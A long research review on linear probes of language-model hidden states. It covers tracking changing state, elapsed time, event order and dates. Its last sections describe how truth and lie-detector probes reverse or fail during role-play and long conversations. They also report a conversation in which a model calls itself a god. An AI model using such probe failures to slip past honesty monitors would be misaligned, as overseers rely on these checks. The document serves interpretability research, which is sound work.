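*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses dialogues in which a user revises a meal preference or a learning style several times before a question asks for the latest one. When the models gave an outdated answer, a linear probe at the answer position still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3–6% after shuffling the labels. This is consistent with the near-chance result from the booking dialogues, because here the question has already named the preference, so the model could already have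 retrieved its value.

In Qwen, attention leaned more towards the old values when the model failed than when it succeeded. In a finer test on a small model, Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues replaced the attention key at the latest update with one from a successful run. This corrected 92.8% of the failures when the question came immediately, but 8.7% when the rest of the conversation came first, including another mention of the old value. In this model, the new value has to outweigh the old one again each time the old one is mentioned.

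Stronger models have the same trouble on longer logs. On logs with 2,048 dependent operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18, and the output limit cut off another nine of its answers. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final state. Both now have newer successors.

### Plans, programs and agents

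Probes on other material often score very well on some properties and very poorly on others, and the high scores tend to have simple explanations. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained Gemma-2-9B to produce plans for stacking blocks. The training texts gave a goal, a starting layout and a list of actions, but no layouts in between. Linear probes at intermediate steps detected almost perfectly whether the robot's arm was empty, but did poorly on which block was on top of which.

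Whether the arm is full requires no tracking, because the latest action settles it. The arm is full after picking up a block and empty after putting one down. A block's position, however, may depend on an action many steps back. Emami and colleagues also point out that the labels for the arm are evenly balanced, while most pairs of blocks are not stacked, and this imbalance alone would lower the score they used. Both explanations probably apply.

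Programs give a similar result. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained a transformer on lists of variable assignments and probed it after each line for the value of every variable. At the best layer, the probe recovered 30.9% of the assigned values and the complete program state 8.9% of the time. The model was still good at its task, and patching showed that it passes specific values along through specialised attention patterns. The paper attributes the low probe accuracy to the model tracking only the variables that matter for the answer.

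*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* also tried the box task. A probe read where the text had first placed an object with an accuracy of 0.54–0.87, but its later location with only 0.00–0.29. For variables in Python programs it found some signal, since probes beat the baseline of guessing among the values in the context even when the model gave the wrong answer. However, they never did better than the model's own scores for the candidate answers, so they uncovered nothing that the output lacked. (The paper acknowledges that some of its data and code are not yet public.)

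High probe scores on agents need the same care. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b moves through a small maze with a locked door. Before the model reasoned about its next move, probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Afterwards, their accuracy was about 89%. But at every step the prompt includes the current maze and whether the agent has the key, without any history. The probes therefore show that the model encoded information from its prompt, in a task that didn't require it to track changes.

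### A login session with six states

One recent experiment does find a changing state at every step of a text, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from an August 2026 forum post by a single author, who tested one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The model read about 4,000 artificial logs of an agent using a login page. The rules allow reading at any time but writing only after a login. Three failed attempts lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count of failures. At any point the session is in one of six states: logged in, locked, logged out with zero, one or two failures, or in violation of a rule. The state never appears in the log, and the third failure produces the same error message as the first two. After each event, a linear probe predicted the session's state from the model's hidden state.

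The probe was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common state and 76.9% for a classifier that used only the words of the log. An untrained copy of the model did much worse. A control with meaningless labels that depended on the phrasing showed that success in early layers came partly from memorising templates. For this reason, the reported results are from layer 18, even though layer 4 scored higher.

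The more interesting comparison concerns order. Take a log with two failed attempts, one login and one logout. If the failures come first, the logout resets the count and the session ends with zero failures. If they come last, it ends with two. A method that only counts events cannot distinguish these logs, so the best it can do is to name whichever state is more common for that set of events. Averaged over all sets $b$ of events, its highest possible accuracy is

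$$\sum_b p(b)\,\max_s p(s \mid b)$$

where $s$ runs over the states. This is an order-blind ceiling. It is a stricter standard than the score of any particular word-counting classifier, because no method that ignores order can exceed it, however well someone trains it. On the positions where order decides the state, the ceiling was 60.4%. The word classifier reached 53%, and the probe reached 80.8%.

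So the hidden states reflect the order of events, not just their number. But the model may not be updating a state step by step. Each login or logout overrides the earlier ones, so the model could simply find the latest such event. Because that rule depends on order, it would also beat the ceiling. A classifier given the last few events in order would have been a stronger baseline.

### Two failures or a lockout

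The probe could not tell "two failures" from "locked", a distinction that requires counting. It recognised "two failures" 70% of the time, compared with 96% for "logged in" and "zero failures", and when it was wrong it usually chose "locked". On the positions where order matters, it chose correctly between "two failures" and "locked" in 50.8% of cases, which is about chance. No layer did meaningfully better. In a second set with different wording, stating the rules at the start of the log raised the figure only to 56%.

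The errors also changed with the number of filler turns, meaning uneventful lines after the last failed attempt.

| Filler turns since the last failure | "Two failures" read correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| 2–4 | 34% |
| 5–8 | 10% |

For locked accounts, the figure instead rose from 59% right after the last failure to 96%. The author concludes that the model becomes more certain of a lockout as time passes.

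The probe may be detecting the distance from the last failure rather than the account's state. A locked account stays locked, so its log can continue with uneventful lines, while a user with two failures will often try again soon. If the logs follow this pattern, a long gap since the last failure is a good clue that the account is locked, and a probe would learn to use it whether or not the model encodes the account's state. Training the probe on data in which both states are equally common at every distance from the last failure would distinguish the two explanations.

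The figures are also consistent with hidden states that encode a count of failures at first. Immediately after the last failure, the two accuracies average about 70%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two states. After many filler turns, they average 53%. The higher early accuracy could come from logs in which the number of failures alone gives the answer, or from a weak signal that fades.

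### The split-half check

When a probe wrongly predicts "locked", the model may be encoding a lockout, or it may be encoding nothing useful, in which case the prediction is a guess. The confusion matrix can't distinguish these cases, and neither can the probe's confidence, which was 79–93% on these errors.

The author trained two new probes on separate halves of the logs and compared their answers where the original probe had been wrong. If the hidden states contain a definite but mistaken count, both probes should find it and give the same wrong answer. If they contain no count, each probe will rely on chance patterns in its own training data, and the two will often disagree. The probes agreed in 33.8% of these cases. The highest agreement for any pair of states that the original probe had confused was 62.3%. The author concludes that the model does not store the count at all.

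Low agreement fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. Two linear probes would also disagree if the model encoded the count nonlinearly, or so faintly that half of the logs were not enough to learn it. The model might also hold the information at the earlier failed attempts and collect it only when predicting the result of the next one, as the box models seem to do. Finally, the check covers only positions where the first probe failed, and many of these will be borderline cases on which even two good probes can easily differ.

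The 33.8% agreement is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two probes that guessed at random between "two failures" and "locked", with equal odds, would agree half the time. Since the actual figure is lower, the probes must often have chosen a third state or favoured opposite answers. This is hard to reconcile with the drift, because if long gaps push the readout towards "locked" so reliably, two probes trained on different halves should have made the same mistakes.

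High agreement would not have proved that the model represents the wrong count either, because two probes can share a bias that comes from the data. The check is still worth running, since it takes little work and can expose errors that depend on the training sample, but it only measures how stable the probe's errors are. Finding out whether the model has the wrong count would require testing its behavior, for instance whether it predicts that a further login attempt will be refused. The author planned such a test but did not carry it out.

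### Why both results can hold

The box experiments found no running record, while the login probe decoded the state after every event. But the two tasks require very different amounts of information. A login session has a single state with six possible values. Nine objects can be arranged in seven boxes in tens of millions of ways, and the global probes tried to decode the entire arrangement from one vector.

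The login state also determines whether the next attempt to write succeeds, so training on next-token prediction favors computing it at each event. By contrast, the contents of Box 4 affect the next sentence of a box text only if somebody asks about Box 4. The slots in the booking dialogues fit this pattern, since the model's hidden state before the query contained the general outline but few of the exact values.

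The studies also differ in the positions and layers they probed. The login probe read the hidden state at each event, at a layer well inside the network. The global probes read the end of the question, when only one box still mattered, and the box probes at earlier operations used only the last layer. Tang and colleagues also tried the full stop after the last operation and found it less informative than the final "the". Nobody has yet run the closest equivalent of the login study on boxes, which would track a single object at every full stop, using the middle layers.

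The two studies may describe the same ability. Most login states follow from the latest login or logout, and a model can find that event by attention, as it can find the last sentence that moved a key. The probe fails where the answer depends on adding up several identical events, which no single lookup can do. Neither study edited the hidden state at one event to test whether the readout at the next event would change to match, so the model may carry the login state forward or look it up again at each event.

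## Elapsed time and the order of events

The probe on the login logs confused "two failures" with "locked" more often as more uneventful lines followed the last failed attempt. Hidden states may therefore encode how long ago something happened, and several studies from 2026 probe for such information directly. These studies use "temporal" in four senses, which a short story can illustrate: "On 3 July Ana unlocked the drawer. Ben read the letter inside. Ana had found the key a week earlier."

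| Kind of time | Question at the last full stop | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | How many sentences ago did the text report the unlocking? | Two |
| Text order | Which came first in the text, the unlocking or the finding? | The unlocking |
| Story order | Which happened first? | The finding |
| Calendar date | When did Ana find the key? | 26 June |

The last sentence is a flashback, so the text order differs from the story order. A probe that uses only text order would get this pair backwards, but it would do well on most stories because writers usually tell events in the order they happened.

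### Two timers in one text

*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) tests whether pretrained models can keep track of two elapsed times at once. Each test document has 48 four-word sentences. The language switches between English and German every three sentences, and the topic switches between a house and a field every four, with starting points that vary between documents. The two elapsed times are the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic switch.

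| Sentence | Language timer | Topic timer |
|---|---|---|
| The mountain is high. | 2 | 0 |
| Der Fluss ist breit. (The river is wide.) | 0 | 1 |
| Der Stein ist grau. (The stone is grey.) | 1 | 2 |
| Der Wald ist dunkel. (The forest is dark.) | 2 | 3 |
| The chair is heavy. | 0 | 0 |

These numbers never appear in the text, and knowing one timer's value doesn't help predict the other's. The researchers left out sentences with a topic value of 3, so each timer has three possible values and chance accuracy is 33.3%.

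They took the hidden state at the end of each sentence from the middle layer of each of ten models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each document's average hidden state and any smooth trend over its 48 sentences, to stop the probes from relying on a sentence's position in the document. Linear probes then read the language timer with 84–96% accuracy, depending on the model, and the topic timer with 40–53%. Without the sentences that make a switch, only the timer values 1 and 2 remain, so chance is 50%. Average accuracy was then 89.3% for the language timer and 59.8% for the topic timer. So the probes detect more than whether something has just changed, though the evidence for the topic timer is weak.

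A simple record of recent languages would not be enough for the linear probe to read the language timer. The sequences German–English–English and English–German–German both put the timer at 1, but any weighted sum of the three languages that is high for one sequence is low for the other. The labels "black" and "white" caused the same difficulty in Othello. The hidden state must encode something closer to "same language as before", whichever language that is.

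### Removing one timer

High accuracy for both timers does not show whether they depend on the same directions in the hidden state. For each timer, the average hidden states for the values 0, 1 and 2 define a plane. Zhang and Marin-Llobet erased one plane at a time from the hidden states and trained new probes on the result. They used separate documents to find the planes, train the probes and test the probes.

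| Accuracy (%) | Nothing removed | Own plane removed | Other timer's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language timer | 89.7 | 42.6 | 88.8 |
| Topic timer | 48.6 | 39.9 | 48.1 |

Removing a timer's own plane eliminated 84% of the above-chance accuracy for language and 57% for topic, while removing the other timer's plane eliminated less than 3% in both cases. All ten models showed this pattern. It also appeared in 3,000 human-written conversations, with timers for a common type of utterance and for expressions of emotion. In those conversations, removing the other timer's plane reduced accuracy about an eighth as much as removing the timer's own plane.

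A further test used irregular gaps of three to five sentences between language switches, and the timers were about as separable as before. This helps distinguish elapsed time from a countdown to the next switch. If the language switches exactly every three sentences, a probe for elapsed time could be reading a countdown, because "two sentences since the last switch" also means that the next sentence will switch. With irregular gaps, the text does not determine when the next switch will come, so the hidden state cannot contain an exact countdown.

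The two planes overlap. The smaller angle between them averages 54°, compared with about 80° for unrelated planes. A probe restricted to the topic plane can read the language timer 17 points above chance, although planes built from shuffled labels give about 11 points. Removing the topic plane reduces accuracy on the language timer so little because the new probe can find the same information elsewhere.

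### An additive code for up to 51 values

With three values each, the timers have nine joint states. If the model represents the timers separately, moving the language timer from 1 to 2 should shift the average hidden state by the same amount whatever the topic timer is. Zhang and Marin-Llobet tested this with an additive model of the nine averages:

$$\mu(a,b) = m + u_a + v_b + \epsilon_{ab}$$

$m$ is the overall average, $u_a$ and $v_b$ are the contributions of the language and topic values, and $\epsilon_{ab}$ is what they leave unexplained. $\epsilon_{ab}$ accounted for 10.1% of the variance among the nine averages. Shuffled labels gave about 50%, as expected from pure noise, because $\epsilon$ covers four of the eight independent differences among nine averages. Simulated data with exactly additive timers gave 5.2% through sampling error alone, so the timers do interact, but only slightly.

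The additive model also predicted the averages for new documents well. When fitted on half of the documents, it explained 81.0% of the variance among the averages in the other half. Using the first half's nine averages directly as predictions explained less, 78.2%, presumably because this also copies their noise.

Three values are too few to distinguish a timer from a few special cases, so the researchers lengthened the schedules. The table shows the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true timer values for four models. The last two columns show how much the correlation fell after the removals.

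| Timer values | Correlation | Dimensions used | Lost without own directions | Lost without the other timer's directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 84.9% | 0.15% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 2.50 | 75.3% | 0.44% |
| 11 | 0.87 | 3.25 | 79.9% | 2.05% |
| 21 | 0.87 | 3.48 | 79.8% | 2.96% |
| 51 | 0.86 | 3.98 | 84.6% | 4.86% |

The models represent 51 values in about four dimensions, so they do not need a separate direction for every count. The timers gradually become harder to separate, since random directions cause a drop of only 0.76% at the longest setting. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, size made no consistent difference.

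### Changing the timer without changing the output

The models respond to the schedule. If the language has been switching every three sentences, a switch is due when the timer reaches 2, but if it has been switching every four, the switch is still one sentence away. Zhang and Marin-Llobet compared the probabilities of the same next sentence in English and in German under both schedules, then subtracted the difference between the schedules at timer value 1, when neither has a switch due. In all ten models, the remaining effect favoured a switch when one was due. It ranged from 1.78 to 4.14 in log odds, which multiplies the odds of a switch by about 6 to 60. An untrained copy of one model showed an effect in the opposite direction.

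The researchers then edited the timer by shifting the hidden state at the end of a sentence, within the timer's plane, from the average for one value towards the average for another. The probe read the new value in 94.2% of cases, compared with 6.6% after random edits of the same size. Edits half as large changed the reading of the intended timer in 47.6% of cases and left the other timer's reading unchanged in 93.2%.

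These edits barely affected the text the models would write next. Shifting the language timer from 1 to 2 changed the log odds of a language switch by 0.005 on average, compared with 0.009 for an equally large shift of the topic timer. The language edit had the more positive effect in five of the ten models, as expected if the difference were noise. Half-strength edits gave similar results.

The researchers could decode the timer, separate it from another timer and set it to a chosen value, but the edits had no consistent timer-specific effect on the continuation. This is a strong reason not to treat an editable readout as a causal variable. The position of the edit doesn't obviously explain the failure, because the model predicts the next sentence's first word from the edited token, and that word usually reveals the language.

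But they edited only one layer, halfway through the network. Later layers can attend to the earlier sentences and recompute when the language last switched. Researchers studying Othello models repeated their edits across layers for this reason, and the same could be tried here. The continuation test also covered only the language timer's step from 1 to 2, so it cannot rule out that the models use other parts of the code.

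### Counting down to a target length

To write a sentence of exactly ten words, a model has to keep track of how many words are left. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a given length and last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For lengths up to ten words, the model almost always matched the requested length exactly.

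To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differ only in the sentence length they specify, such as 12 words and 8 words. They stopped the 12-word sentence after seven words and replaced the hidden state at the prompt's "-word" token with the one from the 8-word prompt. The model became much more likely to write the final word immediately. This worked from around layer 4 to layer 18 and then abruptly stopped, which suggests that later tokens read the length from "-word" at layer 18.

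Only three attention heads in that layer took noticeable output from this token. One was most active fairly early in the sentence, another became active around the middle, and the third peaked at the end. Their combined output rose smoothly until just before the target length, so Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads.

The target length can also be implicit. After two random 40-character strings, the model predicts that a third string will be about the same length. When the researchers replaced the hidden states at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length.

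These strings also show how the countdown works. Attention compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens. Here the query encodes the current position and the key encodes the target length, and both encodings vary along similar curves. For two of the three heads, the match is best when the position equals the target. The heads can therefore detect the approaching end by comparing position and target length at each token, without keeping a running count of the remaining characters.

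An earlier study found the same geometry in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it helps determine when the model breaks a line. Probes built from the heads' output also responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells in ordinary text. The patching experiments are good evidence that the model uses the stored length. The evidence for these three heads is less direct because it comes from the size and pattern of their outputs, not from the effect of disabling them.

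A similar comparison might explain how models predict the next language switch even though editing the "sentences since" value does not change their predictions. Zhang and Marin-Llobet suggest looking for a link between their timers and such counting circuits, but have not tested for one.

### Which passage came first in the text

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) studied memory for the order of passages in a novel. They gave Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters the whole of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, followed by two 50-word passages from it, and asked which came first in the book. They also tested 97 people who had finished the book within the previous 30 days.

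People and models were both close to chance when the passages were near each other, and both improved with distance. The models reached at least 70% accuracy on passages far apart. Shuffling the novel in blocks of four sentences destroyed most of the plot but did not significantly change the models' accuracy, so the models do not seem to rely mainly on reasoning about which event must have led to which.

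The models record text order in the value vectors that attention retrieves. Pink and colleagues averaged these vectors over each passage and looked for one direction in each attention head along which the passages line up in order. They fitted this direction to a list of 60,000 random English nouns, so it could not depend on a plot or a topic. For each head, they took the direction along which its vectors varied most, and used the true order only to decide which end was "early".

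They tested the same direction on a transcript from the British Parliament and on four shuffled versions of the novel. They scored the results with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The stored values clearly encoded order, most strongly in layers 2 and 8 of the smaller model and layer 14 of the larger one.

When the question repeats a passage, one head in each model retrieves this code, in layer 8 of the smaller model and layer 14 of the larger. From the repeated passage, the head directs 64% of its attention to the original passage in the smaller model and 39% in the larger, and copies the stored values from there. A head in a later layer could also show the right order by receiving it from an earlier layer, so the researchers required the same direction to order both the values stored during the first reading and those the head retrieves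 later. Only one head per model scored far above the rest.

The model probably learns this code in training, since a network with random weights showed little of it. The code does not come directly from the models' rotary position embeddings, because the head encoded the order even more clearly when the researchers disabled them in the smaller model.

For the causal test, they changed the head's output $o$ only at the two repeated passages:

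$$o' = o + (\alpha - 1)(o^\top w)\,w$$

Here $w$ is the order direction, scaled to length one. Erasing the order code by setting $\alpha = 0$ reduced accuracy by 10–15% in both models, to near chance on average. In the smaller model, the researchers tried the equivalent edit on every head, and no other head was necessary for high accuracy. Strengthening the code with $\alpha = 1.75$ improved accuracy by up to 9%.

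This is much better evidence that the model uses this information than the timer study provides. Editing a single head along a direction found using random nouns affects the model's answers about a novel. Smaller experiments found similar heads in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the head in the smaller Llama model also mattered for ordering four passages.

The code is in place before the question arrives, but it marks where each passage stood in the text, much as binding tags mark the order in which people were mentioned. The model does not have to maintain a timeline, because it can fetch the two marks when asked. Short lists of facts work in a related way: Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found that the hidden state after a question points to the relevant fact by its order of mention. (For "who came next" questions about neighbouring characters, the direction for the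 previous character offers another route.)

### Which event came first in the story

Direct probes of story order are rare. The clearest example is *How About Time?* (Caselli, Dini and Dell'Orletta, 2022), which tests XLM-R, a small multilingual encoder. It uses five collections of texts in English, French, Spanish and Italian in which annotators marked how pairs of events relate in time. A linear classifier received the hidden states of both events and predicted relations such as "before", "after" or "includes".

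This is a sensible design for finding a timeline, because if each event's hidden state contained its time as a number, a linear probe could subtract one time from the other and get the order from the sign. The probes beat guessing the most common relation, though not significantly on one of the English collections, and they usually did best in layers 6 to 8 of 12. On Spanish, they were mostly not significantly better than probes on fixed word vectors, which do not depend on the surrounding text. Caselli and colleagues conclude that XLM-R contains too little information for the task.

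We can infer little from the XLM-R result about current decoders, which are far larger, and nothing about incremental tracking, because XLM-R is an encoder. The training sets were also small, with fewer than 850 event pairs in three of the five collections.

Newer evidence on story order comes from models' answers. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) asked five models to relate every pair of events in 360 narratives, using 13 possible relations between time intervals. One narrative describes a job interview and mentions only much later that the application had been shortlisted in July, before the interview. The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was right on 75.3% of the pairs for which it gave a usable answer, compared with 59.4% for always answering "before". The models did worst on flashbacks, but the prompt made these harder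 by also listing the later event first.

A probe could appear to detect story order when it detects only text order. In the same corpus, 23.9% of the pairs in which one event precedes the other appear in reverse order in the text, so a probe that used only text order would get about 76% of them right. A convincing dataset would describe the same two events in both orders equally often, with wording such as "had found" to mark the flashback, and would test the probe on new pairs of events. A probe relying on the order code Pink and colleagues found would then score 50%, and any accuracy above that would have to come from information about the story.

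### What will happen next

Hidden states can also carry information about events that the text has not reached. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. GPT-6 Sol marked 23,355 main events and labelled each with one or more kinds of change: within a character, between characters, or in the outside world. Linear probes then predicted the labels of later events from the hidden state at the end of each event.

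The table reports average precision for the next event, which is high when a probe ranks events with a given label above those without it. A text-only predictor used the same story text, cut off at the same character, which a separate embedding model converted into a vector.

| Model | Probe on hidden states | Advantage over label frequency | Advantage over the better text-only predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
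| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

The probes beat the frequency baseline for at least four events ahead in every model, but from the second event onwards they were not significantly better than both text-only predictors. Much of their apparent ability to predict later events may therefore come from information about what has already happened. For example, a reader could guess that a story about a quarrel is likely to contain more changes between characters. The probes' advantage for the next event is more interesting, although a stronger text-only predictor might reduce it.

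Jung and colleagues also used the probe's direction to steer the stories. In OLMo, at the second-highest strength, pushing towards change between characters raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and pushing away lowered it by 24. The highest strength had larger effects but produced more repetitive or broken stories. In Gemma, where the probes worked best, pushing either way at higher strengths reduced the share, and much of the output degenerated. Even the OLMo result does not show that the model had planned a particular event, because the researchers applied the edit at every token of the story.

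### Event times in recordings

In audio, an event's position in the input is also the time it happened, so the order of presentation cannot differ from the order of events as it can in text. Primus and Widmer (2026), in *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, tested three models that answer written questions about recordings. They inserted two sounds at random times into 30-second clips and asked whether one of them was present. A nonlinear probe estimated that sound's time from the hidden state at its name in the question, with an average error of 3.5–4 seconds. Always guessing the middle of the clip would give an average error of about 7.5 seconds if the times were evenly spread.

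Shifting these hidden states towards "early" or "late" reversed 71–84% of the models' before/after answers that had disagreed with the shift. The same edits did not reliably change the start times the models reported in seconds. Primus and Widmer infer that the models use a rough position within the recording to compare events, and something else to give exact times.

### Calendar dates

A text can state dates outright, unlike the other three kinds of time. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used linear regression to predict years from hidden states and measured the fit with $R^2$. A high value means the years lie roughly in order along one direction. They extended this measure to months and days and compared it with models' accuracy on 15,000 questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of dates.

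| Language | Correlation between linearity and accuracy |
|---|---|
| English | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 0.75 |
| German | 0.44 |
| Arabic | 0.34 |
| Hausa | 0.10 |

In Hausa, how badly the tokenizer broke up dates was a better predictor of failure on date arithmetic, with a correlation of −0.97 between fragmentation and accuracy. Models probably need to recover the year, month and day before an orderly representation of them can help.

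Bhatia and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. A model that is better overall may represent years more neatly and answer more questions correctly, without one causing the other. The probed dates are also written in the input, so a good fit shows how a model encodes a stated year, but not that it can work out that Ana found the key on 26 June.

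## When the readout direction changes with context

In most of the experiments so far, researchers tested a probe at the same kind of position where they trained it. A probe that monitors a whole conversation has to work at every turn, although its training data usually comes from short texts. If its output changes between turns, the fact may have changed, or the model may have started to encode the same fact differently.

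### Three explanations for one reading

Suppose hidden states have only two components. At the first full stop in each of many stories, the hidden state is (1, 0) if the key is in the drawer and (−1, 0) if it is elsewhere. A probe trained on these states uses the first component as its score and predicts "drawer" when the score is positive. At a later full stop in one story, the hidden state is (−1, 2), so the probe predicts "elsewhere". Three different encodings could produce this hidden state.

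| Encoding at the later full stop | Key in the drawer | Key elsewhere | Accuracy of the old probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 100% |
| New direction | (−1, 2) | (1, −2) | 0% |
| Same direction, shifted by −2 | (−1, 2) | (−3, 2) | 50% |

In the first row, the probe is right and Ana has moved the key. In the other two, the key is still in the drawer.

To find out which row applies, the researcher needs many later stories with known locations, here split equally between "drawer" and "elsewhere". Applying the old probe unchanged to these stories gives the accuracies in the last column. Training a new probe at the later position shows what has changed. In the second row, the new probe has weights (−1, 2) and gives scores of 5 and −5. In the third row, it has the same weights as the old probe and only adds 2 to the score. The old probe still ranks the stories in the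 third row correctly, so its AUC would be 1 despite its poor accuracy.

An intervention tests which direction the model itself uses. Adding (1, 0) to the later hidden state should make the model more likely to answer "drawer" in the first and third rows but less likely in the second. Real models also switch directions. Qwen3-32B, for example, uses one direction for a trait of the current character and another for the same trait of the previous character.

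### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for such changes in Gemma 3 27B. They began with yes/no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "yes" was right as often as "no". They appended "Yes" and "No" separately to each question and took the hidden state at that answer token. They then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to predict whether the answer was right, which gave them a "factuality" direction. Because they supplied both answers, they could measure how the model represents an answer it would not give.

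They summarise the results with a margin score:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the false one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the false one scores −2, the question contributes 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it contributes −3. A negative margin means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones. A shift that changes both scores equally cancels out, so it cannot make the margin negative.

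The researchers then told the model that it was opposite day and added two example questions with reversed answers. The margin shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions also fell, from 99.0% to 11.8%. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and both reversals occurred in Qwen3 14B too.

This first direction may have tracked only the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the true one in ordinary conversations. So the researchers trained a stricter direction on questions asked both with an empty prompt and during opposite day, labelled by the real facts in both cases. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would fail on the opposite-day examples.

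### Conversations that reverse the readout

The stricter direction still reversed in two longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers inserted both texts as if Gemma had written them, then asked questions at different turns.

The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern.

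| Accuracy of the model's answers (%) | Empty prompt | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

The result for general facts rules out a change of direction for all topics, because that would have reversed the general facts too. The change is specific to the topic, but it is harder to interpret than in the example with the key, where the story gives the key's location independently of the model. We don't know what the model treats as true about chakras. A new probe trained on the chakra questions with the real facts as labels would learn the opposite direction whether the model now represented the false claims as true or had only changed its encoding.

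When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as possible, the readout changed similarly. The readout also moved back and forth in a scripted argument between two copies of a model, depending on which side the model was playing. Adding a final turn in which the model criticised its earlier replies partly restored the topic margin in the chakra conversation. Unexpectedly, this turn also reduced the margin for general facts, though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

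Stories had much less effect than the conversations did. The readout hardly changed after Gemma's context included a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious produced a somewhat larger shift. Model size also mattered. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change.

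### Steering in the wrong direction

The effect of steering can also reverse with context. The main probes read a token after the model has answered, so Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer. Pushing the hidden state along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the questions about chakras with no earlier conversation in the prompt, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation.

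But on the consciousness questions, the push had similar effects before and after the conversation, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may fail in another. The experiment does not show that the original factuality direction causes the model's answers, because the two directions come from different tokens.

### Role-playing and its rivals

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. This would explain why the readout changes with the side the model is arguing, why a conversation written by another model has about as much effect as a live one, and why an explicit story has less. The explanation doesn't require a lasting change in what the model knows. But the evidence comes from a small number of conversations, and asking the model a question may itself affect the role.

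The probe could instead be following something that usually accompanies truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 personas that reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. They placed true and false answers under the same persona prompt, so the label could not be inferred from the prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, an earlier probe based on asking the model whether it has just lied had an AUC of 0.901 when each answer followed its original prompt, but 0.328 when true and false answers both followed the persona prompt.

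Another test compared two answers to a request for 7 + 6 in square brackets. "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. On this kind of question, seven of eight earlier probes scored somewhat or far below chance, which suggests that they had learned to detect obedience. The eighth scored high here but usually ranked answers the wrong way round on the original persona data.

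Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on questions where the model had been told to answer incorrectly. The probe scored 0.976 under the shared persona prompt and stayed at 0.900 or above on all three models they tested, including Gemma 3 27B. Lampinen and colleagues used the same Gemma model and included opposite-day examples for much the same reason, yet their direction reversed. Long conversations may have an effect that a one-line persona does not, but the studies also differ in their questions and in the token they probe. Running the new probe on the chakra conversation would help narrow down the cause of the different results.

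Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also found, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, that playing a role need not reverse the readout. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, then measured how a truth probe scored false claims those figures would have believed, such as, for Darwin, that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. The model always adopted the requested identity, but the scores for these claims stayed close to those for other false claims. Fine-tuning on in-character answers raised them by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. So role-playing alone does not explain why the readout reverses in some conversations.

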